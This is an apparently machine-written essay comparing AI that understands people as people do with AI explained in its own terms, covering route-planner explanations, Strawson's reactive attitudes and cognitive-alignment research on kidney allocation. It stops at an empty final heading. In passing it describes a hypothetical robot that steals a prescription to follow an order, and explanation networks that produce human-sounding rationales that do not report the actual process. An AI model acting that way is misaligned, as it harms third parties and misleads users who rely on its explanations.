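# AI that understands people as people do, and AI understood in its own terms: what each goal would provide

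## What the two goals are

The word "understanding" is used for two different goals in artificial intelligence, which makes them easy to confuse. The first is AI that understands people the way people understand one another. The second is a better explanation, for people, of how AI systems reach their results, one that doesn't use human thought as the standard. Constantine Sandis, a philosopher, and Richard Harper, who studies how people use computers, compared these goals in The Conversation in 2017 and argued for the second. A car's route planner is a simple enough machine to show the difference.

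Suppose a driver avoids a certain street on her way to work because her brother had an accident there. A route planner with human-like understanding would grasp what she believes, wants and feels as another person would, and would make the mistakes another person would make. It would leave out the street because the street upsets her, but it might also wrongly guess that she wants to avoid passing the hospital. A second planner might have no information about her brother and simply add up travel times. If she asked why it chose the ring road, it could show her how each route scored and which delays decided the choice.

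Something close to the planner that shows its scores already exists. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a driver whose app sends her through a small town because of a street fair twenty blocks away. She can't see the fair on her screen, so she ignores the advice and ends up having to drive around the fair. The method gives every road segment two numbers, its travel time on an empty road (ℓ) and its travel time in current traffic (u). The planner returns the path that is fastest in current traffic. An explanation is a set of segments whose traffic is enough to keep that path the fastest, even if every other segment drops back to ℓ. All the traffic in the city would qualify, so the aim is to find the smallest such set. Finding it exactly is an NP-hard problem, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on large maps. The team therefore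 lets each segment take any value between ℓ and u and minimises the explanation's total weighted delay.

In one of their examples, a direct road takes 100 minutes. The alternative is to take any one of several parallel approach roads and then a bridge. Each approach takes 49 minutes when empty and 51 in traffic, and so does the bridge. On empty roads the bridge route is faster, at 98 minutes. Adding two minutes to every approach would explain why the direct road was chosen today, but adding two minutes to the bridge alone has the same effect, and the method chooses that explanation. On a real map of Seattle, it identifies the Route 520 bridge as the reason for sending a driver along the longer I-90. The explanation gives delays that are enough to produce the route, but removing them would not necessarily change it. If the bridge in the small example cleared while all the approaches stayed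 slow, the trip over it would still take 100 minutes, and the direct road would still be as good.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that can learn that drivers avoid a street, which makes it only a partial counterpart to the planner that knows about the brother. Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences that would explain what people did. The engineers used about 110 million anonymised trips to fit scores to the segments of the world's road network, so that the best-scoring path between two points would match the path people took. The worldwide model reproduced the driver's route exactly in 49.6% of cases, compared with 38.9% for the fastest route and 42.8% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

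In Nottingham the map data listed one road as private property on account of a gate that in fact nobody closes. Drivers went through it. The model offset the false penalty with a large bonus on that one segment, and the sensible route came back. But what the model had learned was a number attached to a piece of road, with nothing in it about gates or ownership. The trips could hardly have supplied more, since, as the paper notes, many different sets of preferences would produce the same trips. A street that drivers avoid for its potholes and a street that they avoid out of grief leave the same trace. (The model also learns by region and not by person, so one driver's habit would disappear among everyone else's.)

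Three things therefore seem to need separate names. A machine may understand people, at least in the sense of correctly judging what they want or will do. It may have human-like reasoning, reaching its conclusions by steps and considerations that a person would use and recognise. People may understand the machine, so that they can say how it arrived at its output. The table also includes a third system, a program that adds numbers by carrying digits, as taught in school.

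| System | Does it predict people? | Does it reason in human steps? | Can people follow how it got its result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps planner that learns from trips | Yes, about half of all routes exactly | No, it searches a vast network of learned scores | In part: engineers can read a road's score but not the drivers' reasons |
| Shortest-route planner with the explanations of Schild and colleagues | Only so far as people take the fastest route | No, it compares paths across the whole network | Yes, every travel time is on record, and the explanation picks out a few that were enough |
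| Program that adds by carrying digits | No | Yes | Yes |

### Holding both goals at once

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, had already drawn part of this distinction in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019). He divides human-centred AI into systems that understand people and systems that help people understand the systems themselves, and he wants both.

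He argues for systems that understand people with the example of a robot told to fetch a prescription as fast as possible. It walks behind the pharmacy counter, takes the drug and comes home. The robot has followed its orders, but it has robbed the pharmacy because its owner didn't mention paying. Riedl and Brent Harrison dealt with this problem by training an agent on written stories and rewarding it for staying close to how the stories usually go. In most stories about pharmacies somebody pays, so the agent learned to favor paying, although nobody had given it a rule about stealing.

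When a robot does something odd, its user wants to know why. Riedl argues that she seldom wants a full account of how the robot works. She wants to know enough to fix the problem, such as whether a sensor failed or the instructions were incomplete. One technique he describes trains a second network to translate the agent's internal state into the sort of sentence a person would have given in its place. People are comfortable with these explanations, but the training rewards them for sounding human rather than for being faithful, that is, for reporting the process that actually produced the answer.

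Riedl says explicitly that none of this requires an algorithm to think like a human. Neither goal depends on human-like reasoning, then, and the same designer can pursue both. (Proposals for cognitive alignment do require it, since the AI would reason as its user does and report that reasoning truthfully.) If the goals conflict, the cause must be something else, such as limited effort or a way in which success at one undermines the other.

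People understand one another using theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, point out that an observer can see little of it. A man who opens a door for a colleague may have worked out what she wants and decided to keep her goodwill, or he may open doors out of habit, and an observer could not tell which. It is also hard to tell from a machine's behaviour whether it uses theory of mind. Maia, a chess program that learned from human games, correctly predicts a player's next move in about half of the positions that offer several sensible moves, without representing the player's state of mind. In Coloured Trails, a negotiation game, a purely statistical model of human play did about as well as one with explicit theory of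 mind.

People rely on scripts and shortcuts for much of the day and start reasoning about other minds only when something goes wrong, so "as people understand one another" is a less exact target than it sounds. People also apply theory of mind to machines, but as Riedl observes, it tends to fail there because the machine did not reach its answer the way they would have.

### How a language model works

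Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the two goals easier to confuse because their output reads like something a person wrote. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers take an enormous body of text, written mostly by people, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or, in fields such as mathematics, answers that a program confirms are correct. Human writing shows what people want, what they fear and how they argue, so a network that predicts it well must learn a good deal about people, but nothing in the training requires it to make its predictions the way a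 person would.

When the trained model processes an input, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations, which change with each input. The weights stay fixed, so whatever the model computes about a particular sentence is in its activations. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system and how that produces its behaviour, largely consists of trying to read activations. Some researchers expect to find machine-native concepts among them, meaning distinctions that a model uses but for which people have no adequate concept.

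A chain of thought is the text a model writes as its working before it answers. Each token goes back into the model as input, so a longer chain allows more computation. The extra computation matters because, according to theoretical work reported in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), models of the standard design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. The working is in ordinary language and resembles a person's, but *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes a design that skips the words and feeds the model's last internal state straight back in as the next input.

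Millière and Rathkopf give an example from a similar experimental model, which refines its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars, who had to buy larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds, then switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Someone reading the output would have seen the correct answer but none of the working.

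### Two opposite errors

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to a system without sufficient evidence. Ibrahim and Cheng give the example of people calling a model "confused" when it gives inconsistent answers. Nobody has shown that the model has that state of mind. Researchers also describe models this way. Ibrahim and Cheng tested the abstracts of computer science papers by hiding the system's name in a sentence and having another language model judge whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". Among abstracts about large language models, the share with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. The test measures phrasing, and a researcher may write "the model thinks" without believing it.

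Anthropocentrism, by contrast, treats human thinking as the standard for all thinking. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition, which works on numbers it has never encountered but differs from the method people use. They call it mechanistic chauvinism to conclude from that difference alone that the model cannot really add. They judge the model by how general its method is, so they would reach a different conclusion about a model that had only memorised a huge table of sums and would fail on any new sum.

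Unequal tests can introduce the same bias. One study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, added a few examples to the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a fair place to start looking, but that a system can be competent without matching them. That seems right for judging competence, even though human thought is the only undisputed case of thinking with language and the models learned from human writing. The goal of human-like understanding still needs a human standard, because resemblance to people is what it aims for. For example, someone who asks whether a planner understands a driver as the driver's friend would has a reason to compare the planner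 with a person.

### What "understanding" can mean

Whether the memorised table counts as understanding depends on what understanding is, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, compares the possible accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes half the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time, ignores air resistance and gets 76%. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, so LOOK-UP is ahead on this test, although only EQUATION can answer for a time that is not in the table. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, and EQUATION has the better claim whatever the scores, because it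 represents how distance depends on time.

The review's routing example shows that the accounts of understanding can lead to different conclusions about a real system. A model trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but when researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, the map contained streets that could not exist. The model understood the city if understanding is judged by ability, at least for the routes in the test, but not if it is judged by the model's internal map.

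Chen and colleagues apply the same accounts to people's understanding of machines. A person may understand a system by having a correct picture of its internal workings or by being able to say what it would do if things were different. The bridge explanation gives the Seattle driver some of each. She learns which delay was enough to put her on I-90, but she would need to know about the rest of the traffic to tell whether she would get her usual route back if the bridge cleared.

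Two further requirements can be added to either account. Some philosophers hold that understanding requires the right history. If an AI therapist has come to know Alex over months of conversation, and would have ended up in exactly the same internal state had it talked to another, very similar Alex, it is still tempting to say that it understands only the Alex it met. Others hold that understanding some things requires experience, so that nobody fully understands grief without knowing what grief is like. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most in a tool, and that history and experience plausibly matter more in a therapist, a teacher or a companion. A planner that kept the driver off the street she avoids every morning would satisfy the ability-based account on that one point without any record of the accident, whereas her friends avoid the street with her because they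 know what happened there.

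## The case against machines that understand us as people do

The friends who avoid the street with the driver may also feel hurt if she never thanks them for the detour, or come to think that she is making too much of an old accident. Sandis and Harper doubt that anyone would want the same from a machine. Their 2017 essay in The Conversation is short and informal and doesn't number its premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

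1. Whether machines understand is not a fact waiting for discovery. People choose how to use the word "understand".
2. The useful question is therefore why anyone would want understanding between people and machines.
3. People who understand one another also misunderstand one another, and with that come resentment, blame, guilt and the rest.
4. A tool needs to recognise our words accurately and to be sensitive to their context. It needs nothing more, and human understanding would often make it work worse.
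5. So, with one possible exception, there is little point in building machines that understand us as we understand one another. We would do better to seek a less anthropocentric understanding of AI, which will be more useful to us the better we comprehend how it reasons.

### A choice about words

The first premise comes from Alan Turing, whose 1950 paper introduced the Turing test. He called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In *The AI of the Beholder* (2021), Sandis and Harper interpret this as a prediction that the meaning of "think" would change enough by then to make the claim uncontroversial. They believe that this has happened, and that "understand" has changed in the same way, since people already say that Siri understands them.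 On their view, saying that a machine understands reflects a change in the word's meaning rather than a discovery about the machine, just as Pluto stopped counting as a planet because astronomers chose a definition that excluded it.

This leaves out Turing's prediction of how well machines would perform, which an article in The New York Review of Books recounts. In his test, an examiner converses with a hidden machine and a hidden person. Turing thought that by the end of the century, an average examiner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling them apart after five minutes. The article presents the change in how people talk as a consequence of that success. If so, people would speak of thinking machines because the machines had improved, and not only because the meaning of "thinking" had loosened.

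Sandis and Harper's argument can accommodate this, because they say that such choices usually rest on observation. It can also accommodate Soeffner (2023), who calls for stricter definitions in *Meaning–thinking–AI* and argues that thinking takes more than producing content. People choose how strictly to define a word, but once they have settled on a definition, whether a given machine meets it is a matter of fact. The rest of the argument depends on such facts. Sandis and Harper say that assistants such as Amazon's Alexa are not the kind of beings that could care about anyone. They don't present this as a choice about words, and their argument would fail if looser usage could make it false.

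More practically, the premise holds that a badly chosen word can mislead the people who build things. Sandis and Harper blame Isaac Asimov's science fiction for teaching engineers to talk of machines that understand, empathise and doubt themselves. Harper gave a better example in a public conversation that Sandis and Harper (2018) published as *Wittgenstein and Communication Technology*. Engineers he worked with had built SenseCam, a wearable camera that takes thousands of pictures a day, believing that they were making something like human memory. Harper thinks they were wrong about memory but wouldn't have built the camera without the idea. The idea caused trouble when it came to deciding what people would do with the pictures. The engineers imagined a user retrieving a particular moment, such as a first meeting, but she would already have to know what she was looking for. Harper's group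 proposed that people could string pictures together into small stories of their day and send them to a partner. The word "memory" had helped get the camera built but was a poor guide to designing its use, which is why the second premise asks about purposes.

### Bees, sat-navs and resentment

The essay's first example comes from Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher of language, who observed that we can describe bees as having a language in which they report finds of food and understand one another's reports. Sandis and Harper say that if bees could also question each other's motives, grow jealous and bear grudges, the hive would be a "giant mess". A sat-nav with the same abilities might bicker with its owner over the route. A vacuum cleaner switches to its turbo setting when somebody presses the button, and it doesn't need to understand why she wants more suction. Sandis and Harper say that only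 a masochist would want an artificial assistant that could fall out with her or go on strike.

Philosophers call resentment, gratitude, blame and guilt reactive attitudes. The term comes from a lecture that P. F. Strawson gave in 1962 and published as *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). Strawson observes that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will feel a kind of resentment in the second case that I won't feel in the first. Similarly, I feel grateful to someone who meant to do me good, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit me. Reactive attitudes are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. In her book on the lecture, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi notes that we are frustrated when a fallen tree blocks our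 way and relieved when an unsteady board bears our weight, but it would be a mistake to resent the tree, and nobody is grateful to the board.

Strawson distinguishes two ways resentment can lapse. "He didn't mean to" excuses a particular act, but the man who did it remains as open to resentment as anyone else. "He's only a child" exempts the person himself from such reactions, at least in part. We then adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, train, treat or perhaps avoid. We can still feel pity or fear, and even some kinds of love. We may also fight or negotiate with him, but we can't quarrel or reason with him.

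Sandis and Harper in effect give machines a permanent exemption. Alexa has no will towards its owner, good or bad, so her anger at it is misplaced, and for the same reason it cannot hold anything against her. They count this as one of the main things that make such assistants useful. (Whether people really do keep from blaming machines is a separate matter, and one for experiments.)

The essay doesn't explain why understanding in particular should lead to resentment. *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats* (Sandis, 2015) quotes a letter that contains a possible explanation, which Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote to the economist Piero Sraffa after their friendship had soured. Some people, Wittgenstein wrote, cannot make themselves understood to each other. Each thinks the other could understand if he only wanted to, and becomes rude, believing that he is only kicking back. So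 he resents a supposed unwillingness to understand. Nobody thinks a vacuum cleaner is unwilling to understand, but a machine that had shown it could understand its owner might well look unwilling when it failed. Better understanding would not necessarily help, since Sandis notes that friendships also end because the friends understand one another too well.

### What a companion would need

In the 2018 conversation, Harper describes Microsoft engineers who hoped to build speech recognition that would correctly interpret about 95% more of what people said, and who concluded that people could then have conversations with machines. He asked them what the machine would talk about. If he asked it where Constantine was, it might reply that it had combined a probabilistic technique with his past searches and his location, which would be honest but dull. He argued that the engineers had a system that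 takes spoken input and returns spoken output, which people might want for many good reasons. He suggested sorting tasks by whether the machine can achieve the understanding they require and whether the user would want it to. His teenage son had recently been too hungover to know what house he was in, and Harper did not want to learn of a similar state in his vacuum cleaner, which he calls "unnecessary interiority".

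Sandis and Harper concede that artificial companions for the elderly are the one case in which we might conceivably seek human understanding from a machine. They cite the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's warning that it is emotionally dangerous to provide care-bots that cannot actually care but to which people could become deeply attached.

Boden's warning only partly supports the exception. It is a reason to build companions that care, if anybody knew how, but it is just as good a reason to build none, or only ones that nobody could mistake for a friend. It also concerns caring rather than understanding. A confidence trickster may understand a lonely widower very well without caring about him. The widower lacks someone who cares how he is, but a companion capable of real goodwill would presumably also be capable of ill will and indifference, which he could reasonably resent. The exception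 therefore brings back all the dangers that the bee example was meant to illustrate.

Sandis and Harper could reply that the risk of a quarrel is worth taking with a friend but not with a sat-nav. That seems fair, but it makes the exception larger than the essay allows. Chen and colleagues group therapists and teachers with companions, so they would have some claim to the exception too.

### Understanding without resentment

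Strawson's lecture also gives a reason to doubt that understanding has to come with the reactive attitudes. He says that we can sometimes view even normal adults objectively, to escape the strains of involvement, to help with policy or out of curiosity. A psychiatrist may understand why a patient is insulting her and not resent it. Strawson adds that people cannot keep this up for long because they are human, and a machine might not have this difficulty. It could represent what its user believes, wants, feels and resents without resenting anything itself.

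Such a machine would not have to be servile either. Sarkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, argues that AI "should challenge, not obey", because people who hand their thinking to an assistant stop exercising it. A sat-nav could disagree with its owner by warning her that the road she had chosen tends to flood. This wouldn't be bickering, which requires hurt feelings on at least one side.

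Sandis and Harper's best answer is that they object to AI that understands us as we understand one another, and the psychiatrist has stepped out of that relationship for as long as she keeps her distance. If Strawson is right, she can at most pretend to reason with her patient. A machine that was always in her position could manage its users but not reason with them. Sandis finds a related distinction in Wittgenstein, who imagines a man who gets angry when we see no reason for it. With experience we might learn to predict his anger and still not understand him. On this view, a machine that only predicted people would not yet understand them.

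I think this answer works, but it limits the warning about resentment to machines that take part in relationships as people do, and leaves no objection to a machine that reads its user accurately from the outside. The boundary between taking part and standing back is also unclear. Strawson says that the two attitudes are profoundly opposed but don't altogether exclude each other. Bennett, the philosopher who wrote about bees, tried to work out how far they are incompatible and why. By his own account he failed. He hoped his failure would lead Strawson to do better, but Strawson did not take up the problem.

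### Requests that leave the purpose unsaid

The vacuum cleaner is a convenient example because pressing the button expresses the whole request. The owner wants more suction, and her reasons don't matter unless she pressed it because, say, a sock had blocked the hose. The assistants of 2017 mostly handled requests like this, such as playing a song or setting a timer. People now ask assistants built on language models to write to a landlord about a leak without damaging the relationship, or to plan a weekend for a father who has just lost his wife. No system could do either well without taking account of what somebody wants, fears or might take badly. Riedl's robot robbed the pharmacy because its owner left out something that any person would have taken for granted.

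Some of Harper's own examples in the 2018 conversation support this view. Retailers wanted to know whether cameras could tell what customers were after when they walked into a shop. Harper says a camera can register that somebody is standing still but not that she is lingering, because lingering implies something about her purpose, and a pause before a purchase can look just like a pause for no reason. He also describes a study of why people cleared their search histories on Saturday mornings. Most had been shopping, although the team at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was convinced they were hiding pornography. Some were tired of the search engine leading them back to boots, and others were hiding a present from their partner. The search engine had plenty of context, if context means records of past behaviour, but those records didn't show that the shopper had lost interest in boots.

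Sandis and Harper can also reply that they asked for software "as sensitive to the context of our words as possible", which sets no upper limit, and that context can include a bereavement. Harper also describes engineers who had hoped to use AI to predict which of many people with the same first name a user was searching for. Once people began to search on their phones, the user's location was usually a better guide than anything in her search history, because she was nearly always looking for the one who lived nearby. One more piece of data may sometimes be enough for a task that seems to require understanding.

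But an assistant can't learn from a location how the landlord will take the letter. It has to estimate what he believes and how he feels, and if its estimates were reliably good, it would understand him on the ability-based account. Sandis and Harper could still call this sensitivity to context, but by their own first premise that would be a choice about words, and they would agree with many of the people who want machines to understand us. They could still reject a machine with moods and grudges of its own, and they seem right to do so, for an assistant that writes letters as much as for a vacuum cleaner. That conclusion is narrower than the one in their essay, where they ask what the point would be of AI that understands us as well as we understand one another.

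### From one goal to the other

Even if the argument against machines that understand us is sound, it doesn't follow that people should try to understand machines. The vacuum cleaner is an awkward example here, since its owner can clean the carpet without knowing how the motor works. One could reject both goals, which the essay calls sides of the same coin, and ask only for tools that do their job.

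Harper himself comes close to this position in *The Role of HCI in the Age of AI*, a later paper on human-computer interaction, the field that designs how people and computers work together. He argues that to understand a football match, one watches the play and not the players' muscles, and he thinks debates about AI spend too much time on the equivalent of the muscles. His main example is the computer file, which the computer handles as a bundle of bytes that may be scattered across its storage, while the user sees a love letter or a letter from the bank. Designers found an abstraction that serves both, the file on the desktop, so the user no longer has to think about the bytes. Harper concludes that explanations matter only when they are relevant to what the user is trying to do. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay's closing claim, for which it gives no evidence, that AI will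 be more useful to us the better we understand how it reasons.

One way to reconcile them is to distinguish users from designers, since "we" could mean either. Users can ignore the bytes only because designers once had to understand them. Harper imagines a messaging program that first predicts single words and then revises them to fit a predicted sentence. When a writer types "Whatever I sa", the program changes it to "What I say", which fits its patterns better but isn't what she meant. A designer who knows that the program works backwards from the sentence to the word can remove the revisions and keep the predictions. The writer only needs to see a suggested word that she can accept or reject.

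Users need more when they have to act on a system's output. Harper praises LIME, a 2016 tool that helps people judge whether to trust a program that sorts images or texts. If the program labels an animal a wolf, it matters whether the label was based on the animal or on the snow around it. A skier might sensibly treat an animal that may be a husky as a wolf either way, but someone with a different purpose might not. So understanding AI in its own terms is a sound goal for designers in general, and for users when the system's reasoning affects what they should do next.

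The goals are also connected in a way the essay doesn't spell out. If "memory", "conversation" and "understanding" lead engineers to expect the wrong things, they need better words, and they can't choose them well without knowing what the machines do. Harper has since proposed some. Lancaster University's *The Shape of Thought*, a notice of his 2025 book of that name, reports that he prefers to call chatbots "word geometry" engines, and the programs that suggest posts and friends on social media "proximity engines". He wants engineers to extend what people can do instead of emulating human cognition. On this reading, the second goal follows from the claim about words and would stand even if the worry about resentment were mistaken.

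In a later paper, *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, Sandis argues that animals may have concepts that people lack, because sharing a concept means sharing a form of life and its everyday practices. If AI systems had concepts of their own, people might likewise be unable to share them. This wouldn't put the second goal out of reach, because explaining a concept doesn't require sharing it. A biologist can work out what a bee's dance means, and how other bees use it to find food, without taking part in the life of the hive.

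## The case for AI that reasons as its users do

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, argue that many people who delegate decisions to an AI system will want it to reason as they would. One of their examples is a physician whose hospital requires her to let AI decide which dying patient receives a kidney. She can choose between two systems that make similar decisions. One reasons as she would when calm and rested, and the other uses a method that she understands but finds foreign.

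The team, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, argues that some people, organisations and governments may trust only the first kind of system to act for them, and that developers lack reliable ways to build it. They don't claim that it is always better when stakes are high. Building such a system is a more modest goal than the one Sandis and Harper rejected. The physician wants a system that compares patients as she does, and it doesn't need to be able to resent her or grieve with the family.

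### Likeness and faithfulness

Cognitive alignment, as the team calls it, has two conditions. The AI must reach its decisions by the steps its user would take with enough time and information (likeness), and it must report those steps truthfully (faithfulness). The route planner whose explanation cited the Seattle bridge satisfies only faithfulness. Its explanation is true, but it chose the road by comparing every path across the city, which no driver does. A kidney system could satisfy only likeness if it followed the physician's rule but sent the same stock letter about tissue matching to every patient it passed over.

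A system can seem to meet both conditions when it meets neither. Riedl's second network learned to produce the sentence a person would have given, whatever the agent had computed. A language model can likewise write a rationale in the physician's style for a decision it reached another way. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that explanations matched to a person's criteria can steer her decisions, especially if they are inaccurate but plausible. A familiar explanation may therefore be more dangerous than an unfamiliar one, because she has less reason to check it.

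### What people said they wanted

Some earlier studies suggest that people care whether an AI reasons as they do. Keswani and colleagues cite one in which dermatologists trusted a melanoma detector more when its explanations overlapped more with their own, and another in which military triage experts were more willing to delegate to systems they thought made decisions as they would. But Keswani and colleagues knew of no study in which researchers had asked people directly whether this mattered to them, so they ran a pilot survey.

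The researchers recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and dropped the eight who finished fastest or slowest. Participants read about three imaginary kinds of AI. Process-Hidden AI cannot accurately say how it arrived at its output. Machine-Reasoning AI can, but its reasoning is very different from the participant's own and may feel foreign. Human-Reasoning AI also gives an accurate account, and its reasoning is designed to "mirror how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem". The researchers told participants to assume that all three were equally accurate.

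Of the remaining 142 participants, 123 (86.6%) said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI. The participants then chose a type of AI for each of 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including advice on a moral dilemma, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, comparing investment risks and flagging card fraud, and towards Process-Hidden AI for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather.

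The 86.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants needed to imagine only one scenario to answer yes. Many said they wanted to know how the AI had reached its conclusion, but Machine-Reasoning AI would have provided that explanation too. The descriptions may also have biased the answers, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are more flattering than "foreign". And a thoughtful, informed person does not necessarily reason as the user does. In the bail question, participants had to imagine an AI ruling on their own eligibility, so their answers show how they want to be judged, not what they want from an AI that acts for them.

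A later part of the survey separated participants' preference for AI that reasons as they do from their preference for AI that is easy to understand. Participants ranked six systems for kidney allocation, and again for self-driving cars that must choose whom to protect in an unavoidable accident. The systems differed in how they reasoned, how easy they were to understand and whether the user could modify their reasoning. Participants most preferred an AI that reasoned as they would want to and was both easy to understand and modifiable. The same AI without the option to modify it came second, ahead of one that was easy to understand and modifiable but reasoned differently. On the whole, participants would give up control over the AI's reasoning to have it resemble their own. This is the survey's best evidence that they value the resemblance for its own sake.

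Its evidence that likeness matters especially at high stakes is weaker. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how much each of five qualities would increase their trust. The rating for a clear explanation was 0.80 higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and the rating for correcting the user's biases was 0.76 higher. For deciding as the user would, the difference was 0.37, the smallest of the five.

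Participants only stated preferences about imagined systems, so these results do not show that people would make better decisions with such a system. The claim about trust requires that people would refuse the other systems, and a preference for one does not show this. The closest evidence in the survey is that just over a quarter of participants called likeness "essential" for the kidney and car systems. Outside a survey, nobody can stipulate that two systems are equally accurate.

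### Two patients and one kidney

How people choose between patients helps show what it would mean for an AI to reason as its users do. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other rules in which equal differences don't always count equally. One of them thought losing a parent was an enormous harm whether there was one child or two, and so considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. But systems that learn people's preferences often assume a weighted sum, in which every additional dependent adds the same amount to a patient's score.

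Suppose a physician gives a patient one point for having any dependents and one point for having waited more than six years. The table compares her rule with two weighted sums that each give one point per year of waiting. The numbers are invented.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 1 | 3 | |
| Years waiting | 7 | 5 | |
| Physician's threshold rule | 2 | 1 | A |
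| Weighted sum, 2 points per dependent | 9 | 11 | B |
| Weighted sum, half a point per dependent | 7.5 | 6.5 | A |

The second weighted sum agrees with the physician, and a system that used it could truthfully report that A's two extra years of waiting counted for 2 points and B's two extra children for only 1. The system would be faithful and, in this case, right by her standards. But it wouldn't reason as she does. The second and third child made no difference to her, so she never weighed them against the extra years.

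With another pair of patients, the difference in reasoning leads to a different decision. Patient C has no dependents and has waited five years, while patient D has one child and has waited four. The physician chooses D, by 1 point to 0. The second weighted sum ranks C higher, by 5 to 4.5. No other weight would fix this, since the sum matches her choice between A and B only if a dependent counts for less than a year of waiting, and her choice between C and D only if a dependent counts for more.

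### How to build such a system

A developer who saw only the physician's choices might need many of them to find the threshold. Keswani and colleagues propose also asking people for their reasons, then showing them the resulting model and letting them correct it. The physician might see a graph in which a patient's points rise with each child, and change it so that they stop rising after the first. Researchers could test her account by asking her to choose between pairs of patients who differ only in something she says she ignores. They could also hide the facts about each patient and record which facts she uncovers first.

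The other part of the proposal restricts the model to forms of reasoning that the user accepts. She might forbid it to use a patient's ethnicity, even if using it would predict her choices better, or rule out weighted sums altogether. Some restrictions can be looser than others. In one study the team cites, military medics would let a colleague who took more or fewer personal risks make triage decisions for them, as long as he stayed within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions often refused to delegate to someone who favoured his own group.

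Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model of this kind, although it learns from choices alone. It first converts each fact about a patient into points, then compares the totals:

P(A over B) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values for feature i, such as years of waiting, and hᵢ is the rule that turns the value into points. The S-shaped function σ turns the difference between the patients' total points into a probability. Each total is a weighted sum if every hᵢ is a straight line, while an hᵢ that jumps acts as a threshold. The team required each hᵢ to only rise or only fall, so that points could not rise with the first child and fall with the second. For real participants, one feature could also change how the others counted.

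The researchers tested the model on choices between kidney patients made by 15 people in one study and 40 in another. In both studies, it correctly predicted 90% of the choices held back for testing. Logistic regression, a standard form of weighted sum, predicted 90% and 89%, and a neural network 89% and 86%. The new model beat logistic regression by a wider margin, 89% to 85%, on simulated people programmed with thresholds and similar rules, while the neural network scored 87%. For real people, then, the new model was hardly more accurate than a weighted sum, and accuracy alone can't show which of the two reasons as those people do.

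The model does describe individuals in more detail. In its description of one participant, any number of dependents above zero counted about the same, and the years of life a patient stood to gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. But the researchers have not yet tested whether people recognise themselves in such descriptions.

People's own accounts could settle the question only if they are reliable. In the interviews, many participants said that assigning weights and adding them up best matched how they had decided. But half the group had used thresholds or similar rules, and those asked for their weights could not give precise ones. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) offers more encouraging evidence. Its five studies compared people's reports of how they had chosen with the process their choices revealed.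 The reports varied a good deal but were often highly accurate, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Reports about allocating kidneys may be less reliable, however, because most people have less practice at it than at choosing a film or a flat, and four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds as they talked.

Designers must also choose whether to copy how people actually reason or an idealised version of it. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values a mix of educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether to change the model or her decision. That seems right for an AI meant to decide as she would with enough time and information, but it makes the result harder to check, because her actual choices no longer count as the correct answers. Cousins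 and colleagues face the same problem. Their model assumes, for instance, that the order in which two patients appear makes no difference. People sometimes violate such principles, and the paper asks whether the model captures their actual reasoning or an idealised version.

### Accuracy, its price and the data

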